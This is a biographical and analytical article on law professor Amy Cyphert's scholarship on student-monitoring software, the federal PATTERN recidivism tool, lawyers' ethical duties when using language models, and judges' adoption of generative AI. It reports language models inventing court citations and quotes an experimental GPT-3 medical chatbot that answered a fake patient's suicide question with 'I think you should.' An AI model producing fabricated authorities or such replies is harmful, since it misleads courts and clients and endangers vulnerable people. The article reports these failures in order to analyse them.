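# Amy B. Cyphert: career and writing on artificial intelligence and law

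## Education, legal practice and the move to writing about algorithms

Amy Beth Cyphert is an American legal scholar who writes and teaches about artificial intelligence (AI) and law. She is an associate professor at the West Virginia University (WVU) College of Law in Morgantown, according to her faculty page (*Amy Cyphert*, WVU College of Law) and a 2026 speaker biography (*Amy Cyphert*, WVU). Her publications cover lawyers' use of AI, copyright, the regulation of new technology, and the algorithms that schools and prisons use to decide who poses a risk. Her faculty page also lists civil procedure, appellate advocacy and professional responsibility (the rules of lawyers' ethics) among the subjects she teaches.

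### From New York to Morgantown

Cyphert comes from Morgantown. She earned a B.A. in creative writing from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001 and won a Truman Scholarship, a federal award for undergraduates who plan careers in public service. She graduated cum laude from Harvard Law School in 2005. In *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, an episode of the podcast AI or Not, she attributed her interest in technology partly to luck. Harvard had randomly assigned her to a class on torts, the law of civil wrongs, taught by an internet scholar who was teaching the subject for the first time and used examples from the internet and AI. The scholar later ran the university's Berkman Center for Internet and Society.

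After law school, she clerked for Judge Laura Taylor Swain of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. She then joined the New York office of WilmerHale, a large law firm, and rose to senior litigation associate. She worked mostly on complex commercial litigation there, and also took pro bono First Amendment cases.

Cyphert says she has worked at WVU since 2010. In WVU College of Law's *WVU Law's Amy Cyphert Discusses Her Love for West Virginia* (2024), she said that a post in the university's Honors College opened just as she was thinking about what to do next, and that many of her former colleagues found her choice confusing. Within a couple of years she was teaching part-time at the College of Law as an adjunct. She later received a formal joint appointment as Lecturer in Law. She also directed ASPIRE, the WVU office that advises students on scholarships and law school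 applications; WVU ASPIRE's *Amy Cyphert* describes both roles. In autumn 2024 she joined the law faculty full time as an associate professor. By then she had been publishing law review articles for nine years.

### Schools and prisons before algorithms

None of the four articles she published between 2015 and 2019 is about AI. The first (2015) is about racial disparities in preschool suspensions and expulsions. *Prisoners of Fate* (2018) is about the children of imprisoned parents. The other two are about Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. One covers the problem of applying it to very young students (2018), and the other covers restorative justice as a response to campus sexual assault (2019).

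In 2020 Cyphert published two articles on algorithms, one about schools and the other about prisons. In AI or Not, she describes her move to AI and mentions Carnegie Mellon, the torts class and her article on school surveillance, but not her earlier work. The connection between that earlier work and her writing on algorithms is therefore an inference from her publication list, though a fairly safe one. The prison article cites *Prisoners of Fate* for the finding that contact with family lowers the chance of reoffending, and both articles return to the racial disparities she had studied in preschools.

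### Software that watches students

In *Tinker-ing with Machine Learning* (2020), Cyphert writes about software that middle and high schools buy to monitor what their students post online. The software scans social media accounts for certain keywords or features and forwards whatever it flags to school administrators, who decide whether to intervene and whether to discipline the student. It relies on machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from data and revises them as results come in. Parents and students may not know about the monitoring, and it is often unclear who chose the keywords or how the vendor protects the data it collects.

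Schools buy such products hoping to prevent deaths by identifying students who are planning a shooting or thinking about suicide. Every state also has a cyberbullying law, and Cyphert accepts that these laws arguably require schools to police online speech. A person reviews each flag before anything happens to the student, but Cyphert doubts that this review is a strong protection because people without technical training tend to trust an algorithm's output too much.

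She tests the practice against the First Amendment, the Fourth Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, all of which bind public schools. Her title plays on *Tinker v. Des Moines*, the 1969 Supreme Court First Amendment decision that lets schools restrict student speech if it would substantially disrupt their work. The Court applies the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches less strictly in schools than on the street. On equal protection, Cyphert reports emerging evidence that monitoring disproportionately affects students of color, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose as well as unequal effects.

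She concludes that the legality of third-party surveillance of students is uncertain. No court had ruled on it, and she thought a ruling might be years away, so she closes with policy recommendations meant to make monitoring safe and fair for all students. She reasons in part that bias can enter at every stage of building such a system. Because people make choices at several of those stages, safeguards can be added there too.

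The article appeared just as the pandemic moved teaching online. In 2021 it won her the Privacy Papers for Policymakers Award from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The same year, the Supreme Court held in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* that schools have some power over students' off-campus speech, though less than over speech at school. The case concerned punishing speech and did not settle whether schools may scan for it.

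*The Kids Are Not Alright*, a comment in the *Washington Law Review*, describes rapid growth in the surveillance of school accounts and school-issued devices, including searches, emails and messages that students likely think are private. *Beyond the Classroom*, an article on Gaggle, a company that monitors students around the clock, cites research in which over half of monitored students held back their true thoughts online. That is evidence of harm, but it doesn't show how many suicides or attacks the software prevents, which is what the case for buying it depends on. The racial concern has also reached Congress. A document published in a House hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2025) acknowledges that the technology is meant to make schools safer, but warns of a "digital school-to-prison pipeline" that punishes normal adolescent behavior.

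### A score for every federal prisoner

Cyphert's second article of 2020 is longer and more technical. In the First Step Act of 2018, a bipartisan criminal justice reform, Congress directed the Attorney General to build a risk assessment tool, a formula that scores how likely a person is to reoffend. The Justice Department released the tool, called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), in July 2019. In *Reprogramming Recidivism*, Cyphert (2020) asked whether it was accurate and fair, and whether prisoners could improve their scores, as Congress had intended.

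Two outside researchers built PATTERN from the records of 278,940 people who had left federal prisons between 2009 and 2015. They used about two thirds of the records to develop the formula and the rest to test it. Each prisoner collects points for facts such as age and criminal history and loses points for completing programs. The total determines whether the person is classed as minimum, low, medium or high risk. PATTERN has separate models for men and women, and for any reoffending and violent reoffending. A prisoner must rate as low or minimum risk on both the general and the violent model to get the full benefits, which include extra days of credit toward early release. In March 2020 the Attorney General told prison officials to use the score in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic, with priority only for people in the minimum category.

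Congress had required a tool that could register change, so PATTERN had to include "dynamic" factors, such as education and drug treatment, alongside "static" ones that a prisoner cannot alter. Cyphert tested how much the dynamic factors mattered by scoring an imaginary 23-year-old man with a substantial criminal record who behaves well and completes every program that counts. The Department changed the points in January 2020 and announced new category boundaries that June. The man's results for general reoffending were as follows.

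| Version of PATTERN | Starting score | Largest possible deduction | Final score | Final category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2019 | 50 | 19 | 31 | Low |
| Revised, January 2020 | 51 | 20 | 31 | Low |
| Revised, with the June 2020 boundaries | 51 | 20 | 31 | Medium |

The same man could therefore no longer earn early release with the same effort. The Department acknowledged the new boundaries only after the news organization ProPublica reported them. By the Department's count, 4,430 prisoners moved from low to medium risk, while the scores of thousands of others fell.

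The Department's own examples weakened its case. It described a model prisoner, aged 25 on arrival, who cuts his score by 36 points. Cyphert noticed that 14 of those points came from growing older, the largest single deduction, while a high school equivalency diploma took off four. He would also have to serve at least four years of a five-year sentence to reach the next age bracket. Many prisoners could not get into the programs. A 2019 prison budget document put the waiting list for literacy classes at about 16,000 people, although the Department disputed that such lists reflected a shortage of places.

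Her other main objection concerns what the Department meant by "accurate." The Department relied on a statistic called the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking; PATTERN's models scored between 0.77 and 0.80. The AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people, so a value of 0.80 does not mean that the tool is right about 80 percent of prisoners, as many readers assume. Adding ten points to everybody's score would leave the AUC unchanged but push many people into a higher risk category, so the statistic cannot show whether the category boundaries are in the right place. It also does not show whether the tool more often keeps safe people in prison or lets dangerous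 people out.

The Department called PATTERN racially unbiased because its AUC values were similar across groups. Among men, they were somewhat higher for white prisoners. For general reoffending, the AUC was 0.81 for white men and 0.78 for Black and Hispanic men. For violent reoffending, it was 0.80 for white men, 0.75 for Black men and 0.78 for Hispanic men. The disparity was larger in the risk categories. Cyphert cites the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, which found that the original tool had rated 53 percent of Black men in the sample as high risk, compared with 29 percent of white men. Only 7 percent of Black men were in the minimum category, compared with 30 percent of white men. Both sets of figures can be correct, because a tool can rank people about equally well within each group and still rate far more of one group as high risk. PATTERN also predicts arrests and returns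 to custody, not crimes, and police arrest Black people for drug offenses more often than white people, although the two groups use drugs at similar rates. The Department replied that a risk tool cannot correct for biases outside it.

Cyphert used *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a commercial risk tool called COMPAS, as legal background. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by relying on a score whose formula was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the facts that went into the score. But it held that a COMPAS score may not determine whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. Cyphert pointed out that PATTERN alone sets a prisoner's risk category, which gives it more weight than the court allowed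 COMPAS to have. The comparison is limited because a Wisconsin ruling does not bind federal prisons, and because PATTERN affects release from a sentence that a judge has already imposed.

Most of her proposed remedies involved disclosure. She wanted the Department to publish the data behind PATTERN and any source code, explain how it chose the factors and boundaries, and say whether it had used machine learning. The Department refused to release the data, citing agreements with the states that had supplied arrest records. Cyphert was unconvinced because most of the information was already public and taxpayers had paid to compile it. She also asked for more weight on dynamic factors, or at least a justification of the existing weights, and for real access to programs. She was skeptical of the one apparent route of appeal, a petition to the prison warden, because the warden might defer to the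 score or fear bad publicity if the person reoffended.

The best argument for PATTERN is that somebody has to predict reoffending, and people do it badly. Cyphert accepts this, citing research in which algorithms predicted reoffending better than trained professionals, and a scholar's view that subjective judgment is very likely to be worse than a biased tool. Heritage Foundation's *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program* goes further and calls PATTERN neutral, though still a work in progress. Krent and Rucker (2022), in *The First Step Act*, concede that several such systems had a shaky start but see promise of more uniform and less biased results. The developers' odds ratios also support PATTERN, with people in the two lower categories having an 86 percent reduced chance of reoffending compared with those in the upper two.

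Cyphert's criticisms do not answer that argument, and she does not claim they do. She called PATTERN "a decent first step" and wanted it repaired, not abolished. Her case for publishing the data holds whether or not the argument is right, because without the data outsiders cannot confirm that the tool is neutral or that a fairer version would be as accurate.

In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states cited the article in *United States v. Juliano*. The court cited her discussion of the First Step Act, according to WVU Law Library's *Scholarship by Professor Amy Cyphert Citied by U.S. Court of Appeals* (2021), so the citation does not endorse her view of the algorithm. The argument over bias continued inside government and in commentary such as The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022). In September 2022 the Justice Department was still consulting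 outside groups about the tool, and Gerchick and Buskey (2022) set out the ACLU's position at one of the department's sessions in *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*.

### Teaching law students about language models

Cyphert was also developing a course on artificial intelligence and the law in 2020. WVU College of Law's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and the law* describes an online summer class in which students discussed deepfake videos, biased algorithms and the difficulty of explaining a machine's output. Because the class met online, she could add video interviews with people in the field, including a cybersecurity researcher, the head of a data mining company and a CIA officer.

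That spring, at home with three children in remote schooling, she had started reading about GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. It struck her as a "game changer" for lawyers, who write for a living. She wrote an article on the ethics of using it (2021), more than a year before most lawyers had heard of ChatGPT. She said in WVU Cyber's *Professor Amy Cyphert* that WVU law students have learned about such models since 2020.

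Large language models are a type of generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content from patterns learned in training data. During training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a large body of text, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more likely. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

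This process produces fluent prose that may be false. A court citation has a regular form, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year, and a model can fill in that form even when no such case exists. False output that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Lawyers still submit filings that contain them. In October 2026, *Justices ask lawyer about ‘significant errors’ in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that justices of the West Virginia Supreme Court had confronted an attorney over misquotations and "fabricated" syllabus points, the numbered statements of law that the court attaches to its opinions.

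In autumn 2024 Cyphert added a seminar called Regulating AI, whose students traveled to Charleston, the state capital, to present their research to legislators. She also speaks often outside the university. In the first months of 2024 she addressed West Virginia judges and legislators, journalists in New Mexico and lawyers at New York University. That June, the WVU Law Library's *Professor Amy Cyphert Interviewed on Lady Justice* announced her interview with two state supreme court justices on their podcast. The West Virginia Bar Foundation made her a fellow the same year.

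## What lawyers owe clients and courts when they use language models

The *UC Davis Law Review* published *A Human Being Wrote This Law Review Article* in November 2021. In it, Cyphert (2021) argued that lawyers were likely to adopt GPT-3 widely and that the profession's ethics rules already governed their use of it. She thought the official guidance on those rules was too vague to help lawyers, and proposed amendments.

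Cyphert expected GPT-3 to be widely used because it wrote documents, whereas most earlier legal software searched or sorted them, and because users could adapt it with a handful of examples. After one early tester gave it two contract clauses with plain-English versions, it produced rough but useful translations of other clauses.

Cyphert added that many lawyers already used AI without realizing it, because algorithms run the searches in Westlaw and LexisNexis. She cited a study that ran the same searches in six legal databases and found hardly any overlap among the top ten results. A lawyer who searches only one database to save the client money may file a weaker brief without knowing why.

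### The Model Rules and their comments

The American Bar Association (ABA) first issued the Model Rules of Professional Conduct in 1983. They are a template and bind nobody until a state adopts them. Nearly every state has adopted some version, often with changes. Each rule has comments that help lawyers interpret it, but the text of the rule is authoritative and the comments cannot add obligations. Cyphert wanted to amend the comments, not the rules.

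The ABA had already amended several rules and comments in 2012 to account for technology. In 2019 its House of Delegates passed Resolution 112, which urged courts and lawyers to address bias in AI, its ethical use and the oversight of companies that sell it. Cyphert called the resolution "a toothless tiger" because it gave lawyers few specifics.

### Competence

Rule 1.1 requires a lawyer to have the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs. Since 2012, Comment 8 has said that lawyers should keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology." West Virginia changed "should" to "must" when it adopted the comment.

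Cyphert concluded that lawyers may not use technology without a basic understanding of it, though they can get help with it. She pointed to a California ethics opinion on electronic evidence, under which a lawyer who lacks the necessary skill can acquire it in time, bring in an expert or decline the work. A lawyer using GPT-3 would need to know that its output could be racist or sexist and that it made "silly mistakes." It also tended to repeat arguments from its training data, which might help with a routine motion but would be of little use to a lawyer asking a court to overturn precedent.

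In 2022, she wrote a related article with Sean Tu and Sam Perl on the limits of using AI and GPT-3 in patent prosecution, the work of obtaining a patent from the government. Her earlier point about precedent suggests one limit. An applicant must claim something new, and a model that favors familiar text is poorly suited to identifying what is new. This applies less to current models, which developers train to do much more than continue a text.

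### Supervision

Rule 5.3 makes lawyers responsible for overseeing nonlawyers who help them, such as paralegals and secretaries. In 2012 the ABA changed one word of the rule's title, from "Assistants" to "Assistance." According to the report accompanying Resolution 112, the rule covers nonlawyers "whether human or not." Parts of the rule still refer to a "person," and several states have replaced that word to make the wider meaning clear.

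The rule requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts, but it does not make them automatically liable for whatever an assistant does. What is reasonable depends partly on the assistant's experience and reputation and on the type of work. Cyphert concluded that, at a minimum, a person must check anything GPT-3 writes for accuracy and suitability before it goes to a client or a court. A lawyer who signs a paralegal's draft without reading it is responsible for its contents, and she saw no reason to treat a machine's draft differently.

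She also wrote that unsupervised use might count as the unauthorized practice of law. In *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a federal appeals court suggested that document review a machine could do entirely is not legal practice, because it involves no independent judgment. On that reasoning, a lawyer who applies judgment to the model's draft avoids the problem, but anyone who passes on its legal advice without checking it may not. Cyphert called this area of law underdeveloped and did not predict how courts would rule.

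### Bias, chatbots and people without lawyers

Rule 8.4(g), which the ABA added in 2016, makes it misconduct for a lawyer to discriminate in connection with legal practice on grounds such as race, sex or disability. It covers conduct that the lawyer "knows or reasonably should know" is discriminatory. Some states adopted the rule, others passed a weaker version or rejected it, and some state attorneys general have argued that it is unconstitutional.

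The "should know" standard is important to Cyphert's argument because OpenAI had published evidence of GPT-3's bias. When its researchers had the model complete sentences beginning "She was very," the output included words about appearance more often than it did for "He was very." The word "terrorism" appeared near "Islam" more often than near other religions, and descriptions of Black people scored consistently low on a measure of how positive the words were. A lawyer could hardly claim that such output was unforeseeable. Lawyers could not remove the bias, so their duty was mainly to know when to avoid the tool.

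In her clearest example, a visitor to a law firm's website asks a GPT-3 chatbot about a possible race or sex discrimination claim and receives a reply shaped by the same prejudices. French doctors and engineers had already built an experimental medical chatbot on GPT-3. It handled appointments fairly well, but when a fake patient asked whether to commit suicide, it replied, "I think you should."

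Cyphert therefore advised lawyers not to let GPT-3 run live chatbots for clients until its developers could effectively prevent racist or sexist text. Improved models might meet that condition, but the duty she describes for lawyers to review the model's output is a more lasting obstacle, because a live chatbot replies before any lawyer can read its answers.

She was similarly cautious about using chatbots to improve access to justice for people who cannot afford legal help. She cited a 2017 finding that low-income Americans received inadequate or no legal help for 86 percent of their civil legal problems. A chatbot could recognize that a tenant who has been "kicked out" is describing an eviction, explain the law in plain English and direct the tenant to legal aid. She thought this worth exploring, but only if the chatbots were designed with their intended users in mind, because the groups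 most often without lawyers were also the most likely targets of biased output.

That 86 percent figure also supports the opposite view. If the realistic alternative to a flawed chatbot is no help at all, the chatbot can leave many people better off even if its answers are worse than a lawyer's. Cyphert showed that a chatbot can do serious harm, but she did not compare that harm with the harm of getting no advice.

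### The proposed amendments, and the case against them

Cyphert described what each new comment should contain but did not draft the wording. Comment 8 to Rule 1.1 would require lawyers to study the ethical use of AI in continuing legal education (CLE) courses, which many states require practicing lawyers to attend. It would also explain when lawyers could rely on an expert's technical knowledge. Comment 3 to Rule 5.3 would mention AI, describe reasonable supervision of it, and clarify that lawyers must supervise both the system and the staff who run it. A new comment to Rule 8.4(g) would warn lawyers that they could be disciplined for using AI without understanding its tendency toward bias.

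Her first proposal would put a compulsory course in a comment, which is legally difficult because comments cannot add obligations. Her alternative avoids this problem by adding an annual technology credit to the ABA's separate model rule on CLE. She admitted that few states had followed that rule's existing requirements for specialist credits. Florida, however, already required three hours of technology courses in every three-year cycle. She also wanted the ABA to offer free or cheap training because the burden would otherwise fall on small practices. In a 2020 ABA survey, 27 percent of solo lawyers had technology training available, compared with all lawyers in firms of 500 or more.

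Cyphert conceded much of the case against new comments. She wrote that the rules themselves were arguably adequate and that amending them is slow. The ABA began work on its 2002 amendments in 1997, and its commission met for 51 full days. States can then take several more years to respond. By then, she acknowledged, lawyers would be using GPT-4 or GPT-5. The drafters of Comment 8 kept its language broad so they would not have to rewrite it for each new product.

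In *The Legal Ethics of Gen AI*, Perlman (2025) argues that the Model Rules do not prevent lawyers from using generative AI. He adds that competence may eventually require it, just as it now requires lawyers to know how to use email and online research tools. Cyphert raised a similar possibility in 2021, noting that an Ontario judge had reduced a claim for legal costs partly because AI would have shortened the research, but she left the question outside the scope of her article. Perlman and Cyphert agree that the existing rules apply to AI.

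A more radical objection is that both expect too much from rules written for human lawyers. Swisher, in *The Right to (Human) Counsel*, argues that AI will do most legal work and that the ethics system is unprepared because it assumes humans will practice law. If that is right, a clearer comment about supervising AI would help only while lawyers remain in charge of the work.

### Formal Opinion 512 and the states

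The ABA's main response was Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, which explains how the existing rules apply to generative AI without changing their text. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, but do not have to be experts. How carefully they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. Firms should have clear policies on AI and train their staff.

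Opinion 512 also covers subjects outside Cyphert's three rules, including honesty to courts, fees and confidentiality. Her article suggested that a firm might train GPT-3 on its own store of contracts, but did not discuss what would happen to client information in them. The opinion requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before entering such information into a tool that learns from what users type and might disclose it to others.

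State bars issued guidance too. 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA's Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* lists guidance from the District of Columbia and seven states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania. The Florida Supreme Court went further in August 2024 by adding references to generative AI to the comments on its rules. The table compares these developments with Cyphert's proposals.

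| Cyphert's proposal (2021) | Closest development | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| AI courses and advice on using experts, in Comment 8 to Rule 1.1 | Opinion 512 on competence; Florida's 2024 comment on competence | Neither makes an AI course compulsory |
| Annual technology credit in the ABA's model CLE rule | Florida's three hours every three years | Florida's requirement is older than the article |
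| Guidance on supervising AI, in Comment 3 to Rule 5.3 | Opinion 512 on policies and training; Florida's 2024 comment on nonlawyer assistance | The ABA gave its guidance in an opinion, not a comment |
| Warning about bias, in a new comment to Rule 8.4(g) | Opinion 512 mentions discriminatory results when discussing competence | No new comment to Rule 8.4(g) |

The ABA's opinion included none of Cyphert's proposed amendments, although it gave some of the detail she wanted. Florida's comments are closest to her proposals, but this is not evidence that she influenced them. Other scholars had made similar suggestions before her. Her article cites Katherine Medianik's 2018 proposal for amended rules and compulsory technology courses.

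Opinion 512 supports both sides of the argument over new comments. If Rules 1.1 and 5.3 had been clear enough, the ABA would have had little reason to explain them at length, so Cyphert was right that lawyers needed more detail. But the ABA could provide that detail without amending the rules or comments, and it can replace an opinion more easily than a comment that dozens of states have copied. A comment written in 2021 from her outline would also have focused on bias and said little about the fabricated citations that lawyers soon began filing in court.

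### From silly mistakes to invented cases

In a short discussion of GPT-3's mistakes, Cyphert compares them to typing errors. One example is a brief in which autocorrect had changed the Latin phrase "sua sponte" (of its own accord) to "sea sponge." Her examples don't include invented court cases, which few lawyers were thinking about in 2021. The omission affects her advice because an invented citation, unlike a typing error, looks normal until somebody tries to find the case.

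By April 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had recorded more than 1,200 cases of AI errors in legal proceedings in his database. About 800 were from US courts, and the rate was still rising, according to WYSU (2026). Charlotin blamed the problem on AI being "just too good — but not perfect," which fits Cyphert's view that people trust software too readily. The US cases include several in Virginia's federal district courts and in the federal appeals court that covers both Virginia and West Virginia (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

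These totals count only the errors that courts noticed, and nobody can turn them into an error rate without knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. They also include filings by people who represent themselves, whom the Model Rules do not bind. In Wood County, West Virginia, a judge refused an injunction partly because the petition was "riddled" with errors and relied on hallucinated case law, according to the Herald-Star's *AI a useful tool, but it must be monitored* (2026). Comments to the Model Rules cannot prevent such errors if the person who wrote the petition is not a lawyer.

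Penalties for lawyers have grown. WYSU reported that a federal court had ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney who had been dishonest about citing four hallucinated cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) also describes neglected clients and other false statements to courts, so the suspension was not for the hallucinated citations alone.

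Cyphert's general forecast has held up well. Lawyers adopted language models, newer models replaced GPT-3, and lawyers who failed to check the output faced sanctions. Her ranking of the dangers has held up less well, since the prominent cases involve false authorities rather than discriminatory text. But bias may be a larger risk than these cases suggest, because it is harder to detect. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, but a person who gets worse advice from a chatbot because of their race or sex may never find out.

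It is also unclear whether her amendments would have prevented many of the false citations. Lawyers who followed her duty of review would have caught them, but lawyers already had to read what they signed. Compulsory courses would help those who did not know that a model can invent a case. The Banner reported that a Maryland lawyer told an appeals court he had thought of AI as a kind of "super Google." Court records showed irregular citations for 11 of the 27 cases in his brief. He said he had never used AI professionally and had relied partly on an employee's research. Afterwards he took a course, arranged a subscription to a research service and adopted a written AI policy, steps much like those Cyphert wanted lawyers to take beforehand. A course is unlikely to make much difference to lawyers who know the risk and skip the check anyway.

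Checking citations does not address copying, since a brief may cite only real cases and still reproduce somebody else's sentences. Cyphert discussed this problem in "Generative AI, Plagiarism, and Copyright Infringement in Legal Documents" (2024). Plagiarism means presenting another writer's work as one's own, and it can lead to professional discipline even when no copyright protects the words. Infringement violates the copyright owner's legal rights, and naming the source does not necessarily excuse it. A language model complicates both because the lawyer may not know whose words the output repeats.

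### A filing in West Virginia

Dickerson reported on a West Virginia Supreme Court case about misquotations and fabricated syllabus points in a Northern Panhandle attorney's AI filing. The case shows how the rules on competence and supervision work together. The analysis below applies both rules to its facts and is not Cyphert's comment on the case.

The first duty is competence, under Rule 1.1. West Virginia's version of Comment 8 to that rule says that lawyers "must" keep up with the risks of relevant technology, and by 2026 invented citations were among the best known of those risks. A lawyer who had never heard of them would still have a problem under the text of the rule itself, which requires thoroughness and preparation. A lawyer can check a syllabus point by finding the court's published opinion and comparing the wording of the numbered point. Skipping this check before filing in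 the same court falls short of reasonable preparation, whatever software produced the draft.

If the attorney used the AI tool, Cyphert's minimum applies directly, and the attorney had to review the text before filing it. If an employee used it, it also matters under Rule 5.3 whether the office had told staff when they could use AI and trained them to check its output, and whether the attorney read the draft carefully enough to notice a false quotation. A lawyer who had taken all those steps might have made reasonable efforts even though an error got through, but that would be hard to believe if one filing contained several fabricated syllabus points.

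How an attorney responds after learning of errors also matters. In *Jon H. v. Lydia M.* (2025), a West Virginia lawyer discovered that her staff had drafted a motion with generative AI. She promptly told the family court and filed the disclosure it ordered. The court declined to sanction her, and the state's intermediate appeals court upheld that decision, according to Ropes & Gray's *West Virginia*. The ruling is a limited precedent on ethics because the appeals court reviewed the family court's decision with deference, and because sanctions are separate from professional discipline. It does suggest that prompt candor can protect a lawyer who failed to supervise her staff. In the Cleveland case, by contrast, the attorney's dishonesty about her invented cases became a ground for suspension.

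## How judges use generative AI, and whether they should have to disclose it

In 2026 Cyphert co-wrote *Judicial Use of Generative AI: Lessons Learned*, a report on interviews with 13 judges. She said in WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* that people had previously discussed the subject "in the abstract," with little data on what judges did.

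The report came from the TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports court systems, and the Thomson Reuters Institute announced this partnership in June 2024, according to *NCSC teams with Thomson Reuters Institute to inform, educate judiciary on AI*. NCSC describes the consortium's members as judges, court administrators, academics and lawyers. Jennifer Elek, a principal court research associate at NCSC, is also an author of the report.

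### Thirteen early adopters

The consortium's governance and ethics group held confidential, hour-long interviews with each of the judges in October and November 2025. It chose judges known as early adopters of generative AI. They served in state and federal courts in 10 states and ranged from trial, bankruptcy and probate judges to chief justices, according to NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*.

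All 13 judges used generative AI, mainly for tasks where a mistake would do little harm. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* mentions speeches, training events and meeting notes. Some judges also had it summarize long documents or suggest questions for oral argument. Some had tried using it to draft opinions, but only after deciding the case themselves. All insisted that a judge must make the decision.

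A few judges were trying to make courts easier to understand. Cyphert told Law360 she was surprised that some court systems use AI to write first drafts of opinion summaries for the public. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, of the federal district court in Colorado, described related work in a webinar with Cyphert about the research. *Reimagining justice* (Butler, 2026) reports that Braswell uses AI to put legal jargon into plain language when she has 15 minutes to explain something complex to a litigant who has no lawyer. She also uploaded the federal rules of civil procedure, her district's local rules and its standing orders to an AI tool, and instructed it to answer only from a rule, cite that rule every time and say so when it has no answer. She can then look up the cited rule, although she doesn't consider this risk-free.

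Several of the interviewed judges compared generative AI to a judicial intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew. This is a sensible precaution, because a judge who knows the field will notice a wrong answer. But it also limits the tool to questions on which judges need the least help, and a new judge can safely ask it fewer questions than an experienced one.

Many of the judges had seen a tool cite a fictitious case or misdescribe a real one, so they advised verifying everything. Several had decided not to use generative AI for legal research because checking the results took up the time it saved.

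To protect privacy, some judges also kept nonpublic documents out of free AI tools, and others worked only in private or incognito modes. Such modes may limit what a service stores, but the text still reaches the company that runs it. Keeping nonpublic documents out is therefore safer, especially in juvenile cases.

### How common judicial use is

The interviewers chose judges because they used AI, so the fact that all 13 used it does not show how common the practice is. Interviews are better suited to finding out what judges try and why they stop, but they rely on what judges say about themselves. Nobody checked whether the judges verified every output, and few judges would tell an interviewer that they let software decide cases.

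Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* because they surveyed a random sample. In December 2025, they emailed 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60 percent of those who replied had used at least one listed AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent did so weekly or daily. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, which does not account for the possibility that judges interested in AI were more, or less, likely to reply. The survey also leaves out state judges, who are the majority of judges in the United States.

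Legal research was the most common use, at 30 percent, although several of the early adopters had given it up. The difference may be partly because the surveyed judges preferred AI built into legal databases, which can draw on real cases. Of the 110 judges who answered a question about tasks, two said they used AI to "make decisions" and five to "inform decisions." Those numbers are tiny, but they mean the interviewed judges' unanimity on this point may not extend to the whole judiciary.

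Some judges use AI for more than low-risk tasks. In *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, says AI instantly produces a case chronology that would take his clerks up to an hour. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask for statements that appear discriminatory. He reviews the results, but an omission is harder to find than a false citation because he would have to know what was in the rest of the record. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with a technology known to hallucinate.

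Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in the answer because it owns Westlaw, whose AI research tools were the most widely used in the survey, at 38 percent of judges. ChatGPT came second at 29 percent. Westlaw also markets AI to lawyers by promising "the same analysis of briefs from both parties that judges can see," according to Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*. That interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, but the interviews are still worth considering. The report stresses that checking AI output can cancel the time saved, which would be unlikely in a report written to sell software.

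### Self-represented litigants and the loss of skill

The interviewed judges feared that AI would produce a flood of filings from people without lawyers, and one described "dramatic" increases. A judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues complained of long pleadings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous and multiply the work for the judge and clerks. These accounts are impressions rather than counts of filings. AI can also help courts deal with such filings. In the federal appeals court for the western states, people without lawyers brought 49 percent of appeals last year, many of them handwritten, and the court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. Judge Sidney Thomas, who chairs the federal courts' AI task force, gave this example in comments that InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026) relayed from Reuters.

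In the webinar, Cyphert worried that young lawyers may skip "critical learning processes" if they rely too heavily on AI for research or drafting. She asked whether writing has a cognitive benefit "that we're losing." Unlike someone reading a finished draft, a person who writes out an argument has to put its steps in order and may discover that one is missing.

One interviewed judge called the danger "cognitive atrophy." Another feared that all legal writing would start to look the same. Judge Allison Goddard, who uses AI herself, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* that some students now arriving in judges' chambers learned to write with it and may assume that is fine. Comparing AI to an intern makes the concern more serious, because human interns learn by summarizing documents and drafting memos, and they need that training to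 become judges who can recognize a wrong answer.
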